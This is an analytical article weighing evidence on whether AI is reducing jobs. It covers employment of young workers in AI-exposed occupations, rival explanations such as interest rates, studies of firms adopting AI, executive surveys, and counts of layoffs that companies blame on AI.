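The earlier headline figure of 13 percent and the current one of 19 percent come from different methods. The simple comparison that now gives 19 percent would have given 15 percent in July 2025, so the gap grew by about 4 points in 11 months.

The older figure came from a comparison within firms, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's young workers equally. If a bank cuts young staff because business is bad, for example, the comparison counts only how much more it cuts young analysts than young security guards.

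This part of the evidence has weakened. In the first version, the within-firm decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations was 11.7 log points (for changes this small, log points are close to percentages). The team has since improved how it matches job titles to occupations. With the same rules for choosing firms, the estimate is now 5.3 log points, which could easily be due to chance. With looser rules, it is 6.8 log points, which is statistically significant.

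The estimate for the second most exposed fifth rose from 10.5 log points to 12.8. But if AI is the cause, it is odd that employment did not fall furthest in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the instability raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

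### Why layoff counts and the unemployment rate miss it

Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, and 30 of them leave or are promoted each year. It normally hires 30 replacements. If AI lets it hire only 20, it has 90 juniors a year later. There is no layoff to count, and the ten graduates it would have hired don't know that they missed out on a job because of AI.

Those ten graduates may not raise the unemployment rate either, since some will take other work or go back to university. Those who keep applying do count as unemployed, but the household survey records their last occupation, not the one they want. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, point out that a computer science graduate who never finds a programming job won't appear in the data as an unemployed programmer. This is a weakness in every comparison of unemployment between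 more and less exposed occupations, including those by OpenAI and McCrory. (McCrory does accept that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has weakened.)

The group is also small. In the household survey, Atkinson and Yamco found that the share of people aged 20 to 24 working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 to 15.5 percent between November 2022 and September 2025. That age group makes up about 9 percent of the labour force, so the 0.9-point drop equals about 0.08 percent of the labour force. Even if all of these workers had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about a tenth of a point, which is roughly 170,000 people.

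According to CIO Dive, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that the share of 18- to 24-year-olds with a job fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, mostly because more of them were looking for work without finding it. The economists blamed a general decline in job openings, made worse by employers' growing demand for AI skills.

### The decline that began before ChatGPT

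If AI caused the decline, the decline should not have started before employers had the technology. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) is probably the study of programmers and copywriters that The Decoder cited, without naming it, in its report on Altman's post. The site had covered the paper in January. Three of the paper's five authors, including Frank, are also affiliated with the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs.

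Frank and colleagues started with monthly state records of people claiming unemployment insurance from January 2015 to October 2025. They estimated the risk of unemployment in each line of work by dividing the number of claimants from it by the number of people employed in it. The records use 22 broad occupational groups, so programmers are counted among computer and mathematical workers, and copywriters can't be singled out.

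People in occupations exposed to AI normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than people in occupations such as construction. Their advantage grew during the pandemic, when many could work from home, and began to shrink sharply in early 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

ChatGPT's release seemed to have a large effect on exposed occupations when the researchers ignored interest rates, but almost none when they allowed rates to affect those occupations differently from others. Rates rose just before and just after the release, so the two effects are hard to separate with these data.

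Unemployment claims are also a poor measure of entry-level hiring, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each month after graduation, they compared each class's share of newly started jobs in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI with its share of all newly started jobs. By this measure, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already doing worse than the classes of 2013 to 2020 before ChatGPT came out. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broad slump for graduates.

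The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* reported the study's finding that 2023 and 2024 graduates who went into jobs exposed to AI had taken longer than their peers to find them. In the study's October revision, that finding disappears once the researchers follow every class for the same length of time.

They also matched graduates to three million course syllabi. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the skills AI can imitate found jobs slightly faster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had made those skills worthless.

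The early start is good evidence that something other than AI began the decline, but it doesn't show that the same thing kept it going. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that other factors probably explained at least part of the early fall. In their within-firm comparison, the decline became significant only in 2024.

Their August paper covers a longer period. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 points came later, when a correction of pandemic hiring should already have ended.

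### Interest rates, over-hiring and other rival causes

Two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, attribute most of the decline in entry-level hiring to higher interest rates. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). When borrowing is expensive, companies put off expanding, and hiring fewer junior workers is an easy way to save money. Google sells AI and so has reason to prefer this explanation, but the dates fit it well.

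Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022. A tax change that year made American firms spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. Remote work may have made junior workers harder to train. Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, the economist who expects AI to create more legal and accounting jobs, told readers in June that young people were suffering because firms were neither hiring nor firing much.

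Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested several of these explanations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind employment in the least exposed fifth by June 2026, after accounting for differences between the occupations.

| Differences accounted for | Gap (percentage points) | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
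| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, are mostly little affected by AI. However, the researchers say their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Leaving out computer occupations also hardly changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly, which suggests that neither over-hiring in technology nor the tax change fully explains it.

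The evidence on remote work is less settled. The economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler analyzed online professional profiles and found that the link between AI and junior hiring mostly disappeared once they accounted for working from home. When the Stanford team ran almost the same analysis on ADP's records, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work weakened.

The hardest problem is how to treat education. Accounting for it halves the gap, and the margin of error then includes zero. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or something else hurt the market for graduates, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, accounting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better. The researchers find the same divergence in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of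 workers have degrees, so education can't explain all of it.

"Whatever it is," Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "it's not going away."

### Evidence from other data

The gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI is much smaller in national data than in data from ADP, whose clients are larger than the average American firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP sample, but by 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration. Some young people may also have found work at small firms, which ADP's sample mostly misses.

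*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on government employer records, supports the Stanford finding more strongly. It found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries, counted state by state, fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of reduced hiring. Tucker estimated that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

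Hiring in that study fell immediately, which counts against the AI explanation, since few employers could have reorganised junior work around a chatbot within weeks. They might have hired less because they expected AI to improve, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of what it could automate without changing their hiring plans.

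Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in earlier downturns. They measured how far young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen behind their employment elsewhere, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. The relative decline was about 18 log points by the end of 2025. It was 17 after the 2001 recession and 19 after the 2008 recession, both long before generative AI.

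So the pattern can occur without AI. But the recent decline, unlike the earlier ones, came without a recession, and employment of older workers in exposed industries seems to have held up, whereas it also fell in the earlier downturns. Meng and Chen conclude that they can't tell from the data whether AI was responsible.

Economists at two Federal Reserve banks have drawn opposite conclusions from job advertisements. Both used listings from the data firm Lightcast and Anthropic's measure of exposure to AI. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on Liberty Street Economics, found that advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall behind those for other occupations before 2022 and stopped losing ground after 2023. Within the exposed occupations, junior and senior openings moved roughly together, which contradicts the idea that AI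 hurts beginners first.

Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry in Texas in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. By early 2025, advertisements had fallen by about 8 percent for each additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate. They estimate that AI reduced all online job advertisements in the state by 2.6 percent that year. Comparing within industries controls for a general slump in an industry such as technology, but not for an earlier decline in particular occupations. Advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because employers can fill a job without advertising it or advertise one they never fill.

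Results from abroad are mixed too. In Denmark, firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall in early-career employment. Meng and Chen report French data showing that fewer young people were hired into permanent jobs exposed to AI and that fewer of their contracts ended, much as in the Stanford study.

Sweden helps separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, because its central bank began raising rates seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Swedish researchers writing in ProMarket attribute the general fall in job advertisements to the rate rises, but conclude that AI is changing who gets hired. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Employment of people over 50 had risen 1.3 percent. This is probably the best support for the Stanford finding from outside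 the United States, though the effect is much smaller than Stanford's 19 percent.

### How Altman could still be right

Altman's claim covers all jobs, so it could be true even if AI has kept many young people from getting a first job. The Stanford figures are compatible with very different net effects on total employment.

In November 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57 percent of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample. By June 2026, the age group's total employment had fallen by about 2 percent. If exposed occupations would have grown by 10 percent without AI, as the others did, then AI reduced the age group's employment by about 12 percent of its original level. If employment in both exposed and other occupations would instead have shrunk by 2 percent without AI, then AI only moved young people from one to the other, with no net job loss. Either case would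 produce the same 19 percent gap between exposed and other occupations.

The larger loss would come to more than one percent of all jobs in the sample, since people aged 22 to 25 hold just under a tenth of them. If the whole country followed the same pattern, that would be well over a million jobs, but the much smaller gap in the national survey suggests that it doesn't. If the Dallas estimate of at most 170,000 jobs is closer to the truth, gains among experienced workers or in building data centres could plausibly make up for the loss.

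Altman would then be right about the total, while many graduates would be right that AI had made it harder to start a career.

### The comparison that would separate AI from the other causes

To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to know which employers use it and when they started. They could then compare how many juniors were hired and how many leavers were replaced at firms in the same industry with similar junior jobs and a similar dependence on borrowing. If high interest rates or pandemic over-hiring caused the decline, firms with and without AI should have cut junior hiring about equally. If AI caused it, the cuts should be deeper at firms that use AI, come after they adopted it, and mainly affect jobs involving the tasks it took over.

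The Stanford team can't do this with ADP's records, because the firms are anonymous. They compared states instead, and found that employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states with the heaviest use of Claude. That fits the AI explanation, but those states may also have larger technology industries, and so more pandemic over-hiring.

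Even data on individual firms would not be enough to show that AI reduced hiring, because a company that already plans to shrink may adopt AI for that reason. In the cleanest test, chance would decide which firms got AI first, for example if a supplier introduced it to its customers in random order.

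## Do companies hire more because they use AI?

Small American companies that spend heavily on AI have grown faster than similar companies that had not yet started using it, but the evidence that AI caused the growth is weak. Larger companies that have adopted AI employ fewer junior staff than before. Most executives say AI has not changed their headcount.

### The Ramp and Revelio study

Altman said in June 2026 that the heaviest users of AI are hiring most. The best evidence for this is *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), published on 30 June. It combines Ramp's records of its customers' payments to AI companies with Revelio Labs' monthly staff numbers for the same firms from January 2021 to February 2026. Ramp processes companies' card payments and bills, and Revelio Labs builds workforce data from online professional profiles.

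The sample has 21,559 firms, but nearly three-quarters of them never adopted AI by the study's definition, which requires at least $100 of AI spending a month for three months in a row. The researchers ranked the 5,633 adopters by AI spending per employee in those first three months. Roughly the top third, 1,664 firms, count as heavy adopters, and they spent an average of $33.67 per employee a month, compared with $2.78 for the lighter adopters.

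Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the heavy adopters was on average 10.2 percent higher than at the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount was 12.0 percent higher. The lighter adopters showed no statistically significant change in either.

The comparison firms were ones that later became heavy adopters but had not started yet, rather than companies that do without AI. If one heavy spender began paying for AI in January 2024 and another in January 2025, the second would serve as a comparison for the first only during 2024. Economists call this a staggered design. The researchers also accounted for differences between sectors.

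They had good reason not to compare adopters with firms that never adopted AI. The typical adopter had grown by 6.0 percent in the year before it adopted, while the typical non-adopter grew by 1.6 percent. About 34 percent of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with fewer than 10 percent of non-adopters. Heavy adopters' gain looks larger when measured against non-adopters, at 12.6 percent, but adopters were already growing faster before they bought AI.

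The heavy adopters are also very small, averaging 27 employees. Together they employed about 44,000 people, so a 10.2 percent gain is roughly 4,500 jobs. The lighter adopters averaged 193 employees and employed about 768,000 people in total. The estimate for them was a fall of 0.6 percent, which could easily be due to chance. But 0.6 percent of 768,000 is about 4,600 jobs, enough to cancel the heavy adopters' gain. The margin of error for the lighter adopters runs from a loss of about 28,000 jobs to a gain of about 20,000. These totals are rough, because the study gives a firm of ten people as much weight as a firm of a thousand, but they show that it can't establish whether AI added jobs overall, even among Ramp's own customers.

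Kharazian (2026) made a much bolder claim, about the whole economy, in the newsletter that announced the results. His headline was *We can finally say AI isn’t killing jobs*, and he qualified it only with "At least not in the overall sense".

Ramp and Revelio both have a commercial interest in the result. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, which handles its customers' payments for AI, and Simon works for Revelio, which sells the kind of workforce data the study uses. The paper also advises young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. But it does report the figures behind most of these criticisms.

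Stevens, who co-wrote that study, reports a less encouraging finding from Ramp's data in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which covers firms that had relied on online freelancers. According to Kharazian and colleagues' summary, these firms took up AI more intensively and cut their spending on freelancers, and each dollar cut was associated with about three cents more spent on AI. Studies of headcount don't capture this loss of freelance work.

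### Growing firms buy more AI

Comparing early adopters with later ones removes some of the difference between growing and stagnant firms, but it doesn't explain why a firm adopted AI when it did. Suppose one software start-up raises money from investors in March 2024, buys AI coding tools in April and spends the next year hiring. A similar start-up does all this a year later. The two look alike until the spring of 2024, and then the first grows faster. That difference would count as an effect of AI in the study, even though the investors' money paid for both the AI and the new staff. The main estimate adjusts for a firm's sector but not for when it raised money.

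Some of the detailed results fit this explanation. In the year before adoption, the heavy adopters' headcount already differed significantly from that of the comparison firms in 3 of the 11 months tested, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such month on average. After adoption, the gap grew quickly, to about 21 percent after one year, 32 percent after 18 months and 57 percent after two years. For a firm of 27 people, 57 percent is about 15 extra employees, while its AI bill started at around $900 a month. The two-year figure has a wide margin of error because few firms adopted early enough to be included, but growth that large is easier to explain by a funding round than by a software subscription.

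Heavy adopters also increased hiring across most of the firm. They had about 10 percent more sales staff, 8 percent more administrators, 7 percent more engineers and 6 percent more customer service staff. These increases had no clear link to how exposed each kind of work is to AI. A company growing for any reason would show this pattern, and so would a software company that can make its product more cheaply with AI and needs more people to sell and support it.

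The results by sector are the best sign of a real effect. Headcount rose by 13.4 percent among heavy adopters in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms and is where AI coding tools are most useful. Before adoption, these firms showed no significant difference from their comparison firms. No other sector had a statistically significant gain.

### Gains at rivals' expense

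Even if AI caused all of the growth at these firms, their industries may not have gained any jobs. Suppose an industry employs 200 people, 100 at firms that adopt AI and 100 at rivals that don't. The adopters cut their prices and win customers from the rivals, which then cut 12 jobs. With AI, the adopters need only 10 more people to serve those customers, so the industry loses two jobs overall.

| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
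|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Rivals | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| **Whole industry** | **200** | **198** | **−2** |

Adopters grew by 10 percent and the others shrank by 12 percent, so a researcher who compares the two groups finds a gap of 22 percentage points in AI's favour, even though the industry as a whole lost two jobs. The gap is more than twice the adopters' own growth because the researcher assumes that without AI the adopters would have shrunk as much as their rivals did.

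The rivals may instead be outside the sample, for example if a start-up takes its customers from a large company that doesn't use Ramp. The comparison firms would then stay at 100 jobs, and the study would correctly measure the adopters' 10 percent gain but miss the 12 lost jobs.

AI adopters can take staff as well as customers from their rivals. When an engineer leaves a rival for an adopter, the adopter's headcount rises by one whether or not the rival replaces the engineer. The industry gains a job only if the rival fills the vacancy. Otherwise, the job has moved from one company to another.

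### Fewer juniors at larger adopters

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about junior staff, even though their workforce data also came from Revelio. They followed about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to early 2025. They had no payment records, so they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", meaning someone to build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. They searched almost 200 million job advertisements for keywords, then used a language model to identify 131,845 genuine integrator advertisements among the matches.

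By this definition, 10,433 firms had adopted AI. They were less than 4 percent of the firms in the sample but had 16 percent of the jobs. They averaged 546 employees, about 20 times as many as Ramp's heavy adopters.

Until the end of 2022, junior employment moved similarly at AI adopters and non-adopters. It then fell at adopters, by about 9 percent relative to non-adopters within six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, and that trend did not visibly change.

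Junior employment fell because adopters hired fewer juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that adopters hired four fewer juniors per quarter after the start of 2023, which they describe as a cut of about 80 percent. That percentage seems to be based on the average for all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer is closer to a 25 percent cut in their junior hiring. Fewer juniors also left these firms, which offset part of the drop.

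Juniors were about 41 percent of the staff at a typical adopter. If AI reduced their number by 9 percent and had no effect on seniors, total employment at the firm would be nearly 4 percent lower than otherwise. Applied to the adopters' combined workforce of about 5.7 million, those percentages imply roughly 210,000 fewer junior jobs, compared with about 4,500 extra jobs at Ramp's heavy adopters. Like the Ramp totals, this estimate assumes that the average effect applies equally to large and small firms. Some of the young people whom adopters didn't hire will have found work elsewhere, so the estimate doesn't measure the net loss for the economy.

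Firms that advertise for AI specialists aren't a random sample either, but Hosseini and Lichtinger did more to address this than the Ramp study did. In one test they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as a funding round or a bad year. They also controlled for industry-wide trends affecting juniors. To check whether higher interest rates might be responsible, they looked at unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021 and found no sign that adopters responded by cutting junior staff more than other firms did.

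The timing of the 9 percent fall is still suspicious. It began in early 2023, but the main comparison counts a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for an integrator in 2025. Many of these firms therefore cut junior hiring well before any evidence that they had adopted AI. The economists suggest that the firms held back because they expected AI to take over the work soon. Alternatively, something else may have made the same kind of firm cut back.

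A second comparison avoids this problem by measuring time from each firm's first such advertisement. It showed no significant difference in the two years before adoption and an 8 percent fall in junior employment two years after. This result is stronger, but a company that hires someone to automate its work may be planning to cut costs anyway.

Company size could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. At Ramp's heavy adopters, entry-level workers' share of staff rose by 1.1 percentage points after adoption. It fell by half a point at the lighter adopters, which are much larger companies. A start-up with 27 people may use AI to take on work it couldn't handle before, while a company with several hundred already has junior staff doing the tasks that AI can take over.

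### What employers report

Asking executives is a simpler way to find out whether AI has changed their company's headcount. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how adopting AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years". Executives could choose a large increase or decrease (more than 5 percent), a small one, or no effect.

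More than 90 percent chose "no effect". The share was 89 percent in both the United States and Britain, 95 percent in Germany and 81 percent in Australia. To estimate an average, the researchers counted every small change as 2.5 percent and every large one as 7.5 percent. By that method, AI had reduced employment by 0.09 percent in the United States and 0.14 percent in Britain, and had raised it by 0.07 percent in Germany and 0.32 percent in Australia.

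If the American figure held for all 160 million people on US payrolls, it would amount to about 140,000 jobs. That is too small to take literally, because it depends on the values the researchers assigned to each answer. When they put the same question to about 3,000 American employees, the answers suggested that AI had slightly *increased* employment.

This is a good survey of what executives believe. Central banks helped run three of the four panels, and over the past decade the American and British panels' answers about their own staff numbers have closely tracked national employment. But the question covers only a firm's own use of AI. An executive who cut 12 jobs because a competitor with AI took her customers could truthfully answer that adopting AI had no effect. Yotzov and colleagues point out that the survey also leaves out new firms and any jobs that arise when AI makes people richer.

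Morgan Stanley's *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026) reports much larger effects on jobs. The investment bank surveyed 935 executives at companies that had used AI for at least a year, in five sectors it considers especially likely to be affected soon: food and household retail, property, transport, healthcare and cars. The executives reported that over the past 12 months AI had led them to eliminate 11 percent of jobs and leave another 12 percent unfilled, while new hires added 18 percent. The bank puts the net loss at 4 percent rather than 5 because of rounding.

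British companies had the worst result. They lost 23 percent of jobs and made new hires equal to 15 percent, a net loss of 8 percent, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a license to reduce headcount*. American companies reported a net gain of 2 percent. In the bank's later survey of banking, software, computer hardware, semiconductors and professional services, British firms reported a net loss of 6 percent, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock*.

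The 8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with other British data. The number of employees on British payrolls fell by only 74,000 in the year to spring 2026. If the five sectors in the first survey employed just a tenth of Britain's roughly 30 million payroll workers, a cut of 8 percent would be 240,000 jobs, more than three times the national fall. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, British transport and storage companies estimated that AI had reduced their staff by 0.4 percent over three years.

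The samples explain some of this difference, because Morgan Stanley chose exposed sectors and experienced users of AI. The British sample was probably also small, since an even split of the 935 executives across five countries would put 187 in each. The bank's public summary omits the wording of the question, so it is unclear whether executives counted only the posts they cut or filled because of AI. Morgan Stanley says the results probably represent a "worst-case scenario".

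S&P Global, a financial data company, also found a negative balance, but its figure counts firms rather than jobs. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026) took the percentage of firms that said AI had led them to add staff over the past year and subtracted the percentage that said it had led them to cut staff. The result was −5 points worldwide and −6 in Britain. A firm that hired one person offsets a firm that dismissed a thousand, so the British figure does not mean that firms there cut 6 percent of their jobs.

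| Survey | Period | What the figure measures | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | 3 years | Average change in headcount due to AI | −0.09% | −0.14% |
| Morgan Stanley, first survey | 12 months | Jobs gained minus jobs lost, in five exposed sectors | +2% | −8% |
| De Lima and colleagues | 12 months | Share of firms adding staff minus share cutting | – | −6 points |

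The surveys do match the two studies of adopters in showing a difference between small and large companies. In Morgan Stanley's first survey, companies with fewer than 49 employees reported a net gain of 4 percent, and those with 501 to 1,000 a net loss of 15 percent. De Lima and colleagues found a balance of −8 points among large companies, worse than the overall figure. But large companies have also been shrinking for other reasons. The same article reports that 83 percent of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large listed firms, had fewer staff in January 2026 than a year earlier, far more than had blamed AI for cuts. This wider decline may account for some of the apparent effect of AI at large adopters.

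### Testing a whole industry

Researchers have already run experiments that randomise individual workers' access to AI. Kharazian and colleagues cite one in which AI reduced the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 percent. But they point out that such experiments can't show how employment adjusts across firms, since an employer might use the time saved to take on more work or to employ fewer writers.

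Randomising which firms get AI first would keep growing firms from skewing the comparison, but it would still miss jobs lost at rivals. To find the effect on an industry, researchers would have to randomise whole markets. For example, an AI supplier could offer its accounting software to every accounting firm in 50 randomly chosen cities a year before offering it in 50 others. Researchers would then count all the accounting jobs in each city, including self-employment and jobs at firms that didn't take up the offer or that opened or closed during the year. In the earlier example, they would find 198 jobs in the cities with AI and 200 in the rest.

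Varying how many firms in each city got access would also help. If adopters grow by 10 percent when only a few firms have AI but hardly at all when most do, they were mainly taking business from other firms. If total employment rises with the number of adopters, while prices fall and clients buy more accounting, that would be strong evidence that adoption creates jobs in the industry.

This works for accountants who serve local clients. It would work badly for software, the only field where the Ramp study found a clear gain, because a software company in one city competes with companies everywhere. To study software, researchers would need to compare whole industries or countries, which are fewer and differ in many other ways. Tucker's Census Bureau paper comes closest so far because it covers entire industries, but it ranks them by their exposure to AI rather than by how much they use it.

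## How many layoffs blamed on AI did AI cause?

In the first 11 months of 2026, American employers blamed AI for 142,393 planned job cuts, about 21 percent of all the cuts they announced, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Nobody checked whether AI was the real cause. Some companies have reason to exaggerate its role and others to hide it, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

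### How Challenger counts layoffs

The figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employers gave. It began tracking AI as a separate reason in 2023 and has since counted 214,218 cuts that employers blamed on AI, two-thirds of them in 2026.

The tally counts planned job cuts. CME Group (2026) points out that some of these cuts are to unfilled openings and some never happen. CME Group adds that the tally doesn't separate dismissals from jobs that disappear as people leave, and that it misses jobs a company eliminates in small batches over a long period.

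A single company's plan can also make up most of a month's total. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and it named AI among the reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counted 15,790 cuts announced that month in Ohio, where the company is based, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for most of them. If Challenger attributed those cuts to AI, most of the 20,992 AI cuts it counted in November are jobs that one company expects to shed over about four years.

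Challenger, Gray & Christmas has to use some judgement in deciding which layoffs to attribute to AI. In its *Challenger Report* (2026) for July, the firm counted Visa's 7 percent staff reduction as AI cuts because Visa attributed it to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, was a harder case. It eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing its members, and hospital leaders called that misleading. Challenger filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category that included 20,219 cuts in 2025. Adding all of those to that year's AI total of 54,836 would have raised it by 37 percent.

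The method also can't divide a round of layoffs between two causes. Suppose weak sales would have led a firm to cut 700 jobs, and AI allows it to cut 300 more. The tally rises by 1,000 if the firm names AI as its main reason and by zero if it names weak sales, although 300 jobs are lost to AI in both cases.

The share of layoffs blamed on AI is much larger when AI only has to be a contributing cause. National Law Review (2026) cites SkillSyncer, a site that recorded 267 layoff events, covering more than 185,000 jobs, in the six months to 1 July 2026. Employers cited AI or automation as a contributing cause in 56 percent of those events, while Challenger attributed 23 percent of announced job cuts to AI over the same period. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SkillSyncer's is a share of events and Challenger's is a share of jobs. They also treat mixed causes differently, so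 a company that lists AI as one of four reasons can count fully in SkillSyncer's figure and not at all in Challenger's.

### Small numbers next to ordinary layoffs

Goldman Sachs's own count was 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Challenger's total at the end of October was about 193,000. The similarity between the totals is weak confirmation, because both rely on what companies announced.

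Goldman's count averages about 5,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates from a survey of employers that total layoffs and discharges have mostly been between 1.5 and 2 million a month in recent years. The table uses 1.7 million for comparison.

| Count | Period | AI-attributed cuts | Per month | Share of 1.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | May 2023 – October 2026 | 208,000 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
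| Challenger | 2025 | 54,836 | 4,600 | 0.3% |
| Challenger | January – November 2026 | 142,393 | 12,900 | 0.8% |
| Challenger, record month | May 2026 | 38,579 | 38,579 | 2.3% |
| Challenger, lowest month of 2026 | October 2026 | 1,265 | 1,265 | 0.1% |

Even in the record month, then, employers blamed AI for only about one layoff in 44. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported that Americans filed 181,000 new claims for unemployment benefits in the latest weekly count before 4 December, the lowest since 1969. Even that one week's total was nearly as high as Goldman's count of AI layoffs over three and a half years.

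For judging the effect on overall employment, though, net payroll growth is a better comparison than the official total. Most of those 1.7 million people lose their jobs in normal turnover, while other employers are hiring. Payrolls have been growing by only 67,000 a month, so a permanent loss of 12,900 jobs a month would matter a great deal.

### Why a company might name AI, or avoid it

In February 2026, Altman complained about AI washing, by which he meant companies blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He also thought AI was displacing some workers, but he didn't estimate how many workers were in either group. OpenAI has an interest in the first claim because it would rather not be blamed for other companies' layoffs, but others without that interest have reached the same view.

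In January, the research firm Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Fortune, 2026). Attributing 1,000 layoffs to AI makes a chief executive sound forward-looking, and investors prefer that explanation to an admission that she hired 1,000 people too many in 2021 or that customers are buying less.

According to Fortune (2026), the market research firm Forrester also applies the term to companies that cut staff too early, expecting savings that AI has not yet delivered. Altman's definition leaves those companies out, because they would not have made the cuts without the mistaken belief that AI could replace the workers.

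Companies also have reasons not to blame layoffs on AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says doing so can please investors but drive away current and prospective employees, and he expects companies to become more careful as governments start to regulate the subject. At Montefiore, the new contract would have required the hospital to meet union leaders if it had admitted that AI was replacing the nurses.

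The number of layoffs blamed on AI seems to depend heavily on a few announcements and on how fashionable it is to blame AI. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, about 8,700 in August, September and October combined, and 20,992 in November. Changes in AI's usefulness don't explain that drop and rebound. Large layoffs are announced irregularly, though, so some of the swing would occur even if every company reported its reasons accurately.

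Companies could have produced the whole rise in layoffs attributed to AI by relabelling ordinary layoffs. Between the first 11 months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, announced cuts attributed to AI rose by 88,000, while cuts for other reasons fell by roughly 290,000, even leaving out government cuts, which were exceptionally large in 2025. But the same pattern would appear if the economy had improved and AI had really begun to replace people, so it can't show how much AI washing there was.

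### What companies said and did

In 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that he expected generative AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" within a few years, as quoted by the New York City Comptroller (2025). When the company later cut 16,000 jobs, it said the cuts had nothing to do with AI. Both statements can be true, since Jassy was describing the future. A count based on companies' stated reasons would exclude all 16,000 jobs, but someone relying on Jassy's forecast might include them. That choice would change Challenger's total since 2023 by more than 7 percent.

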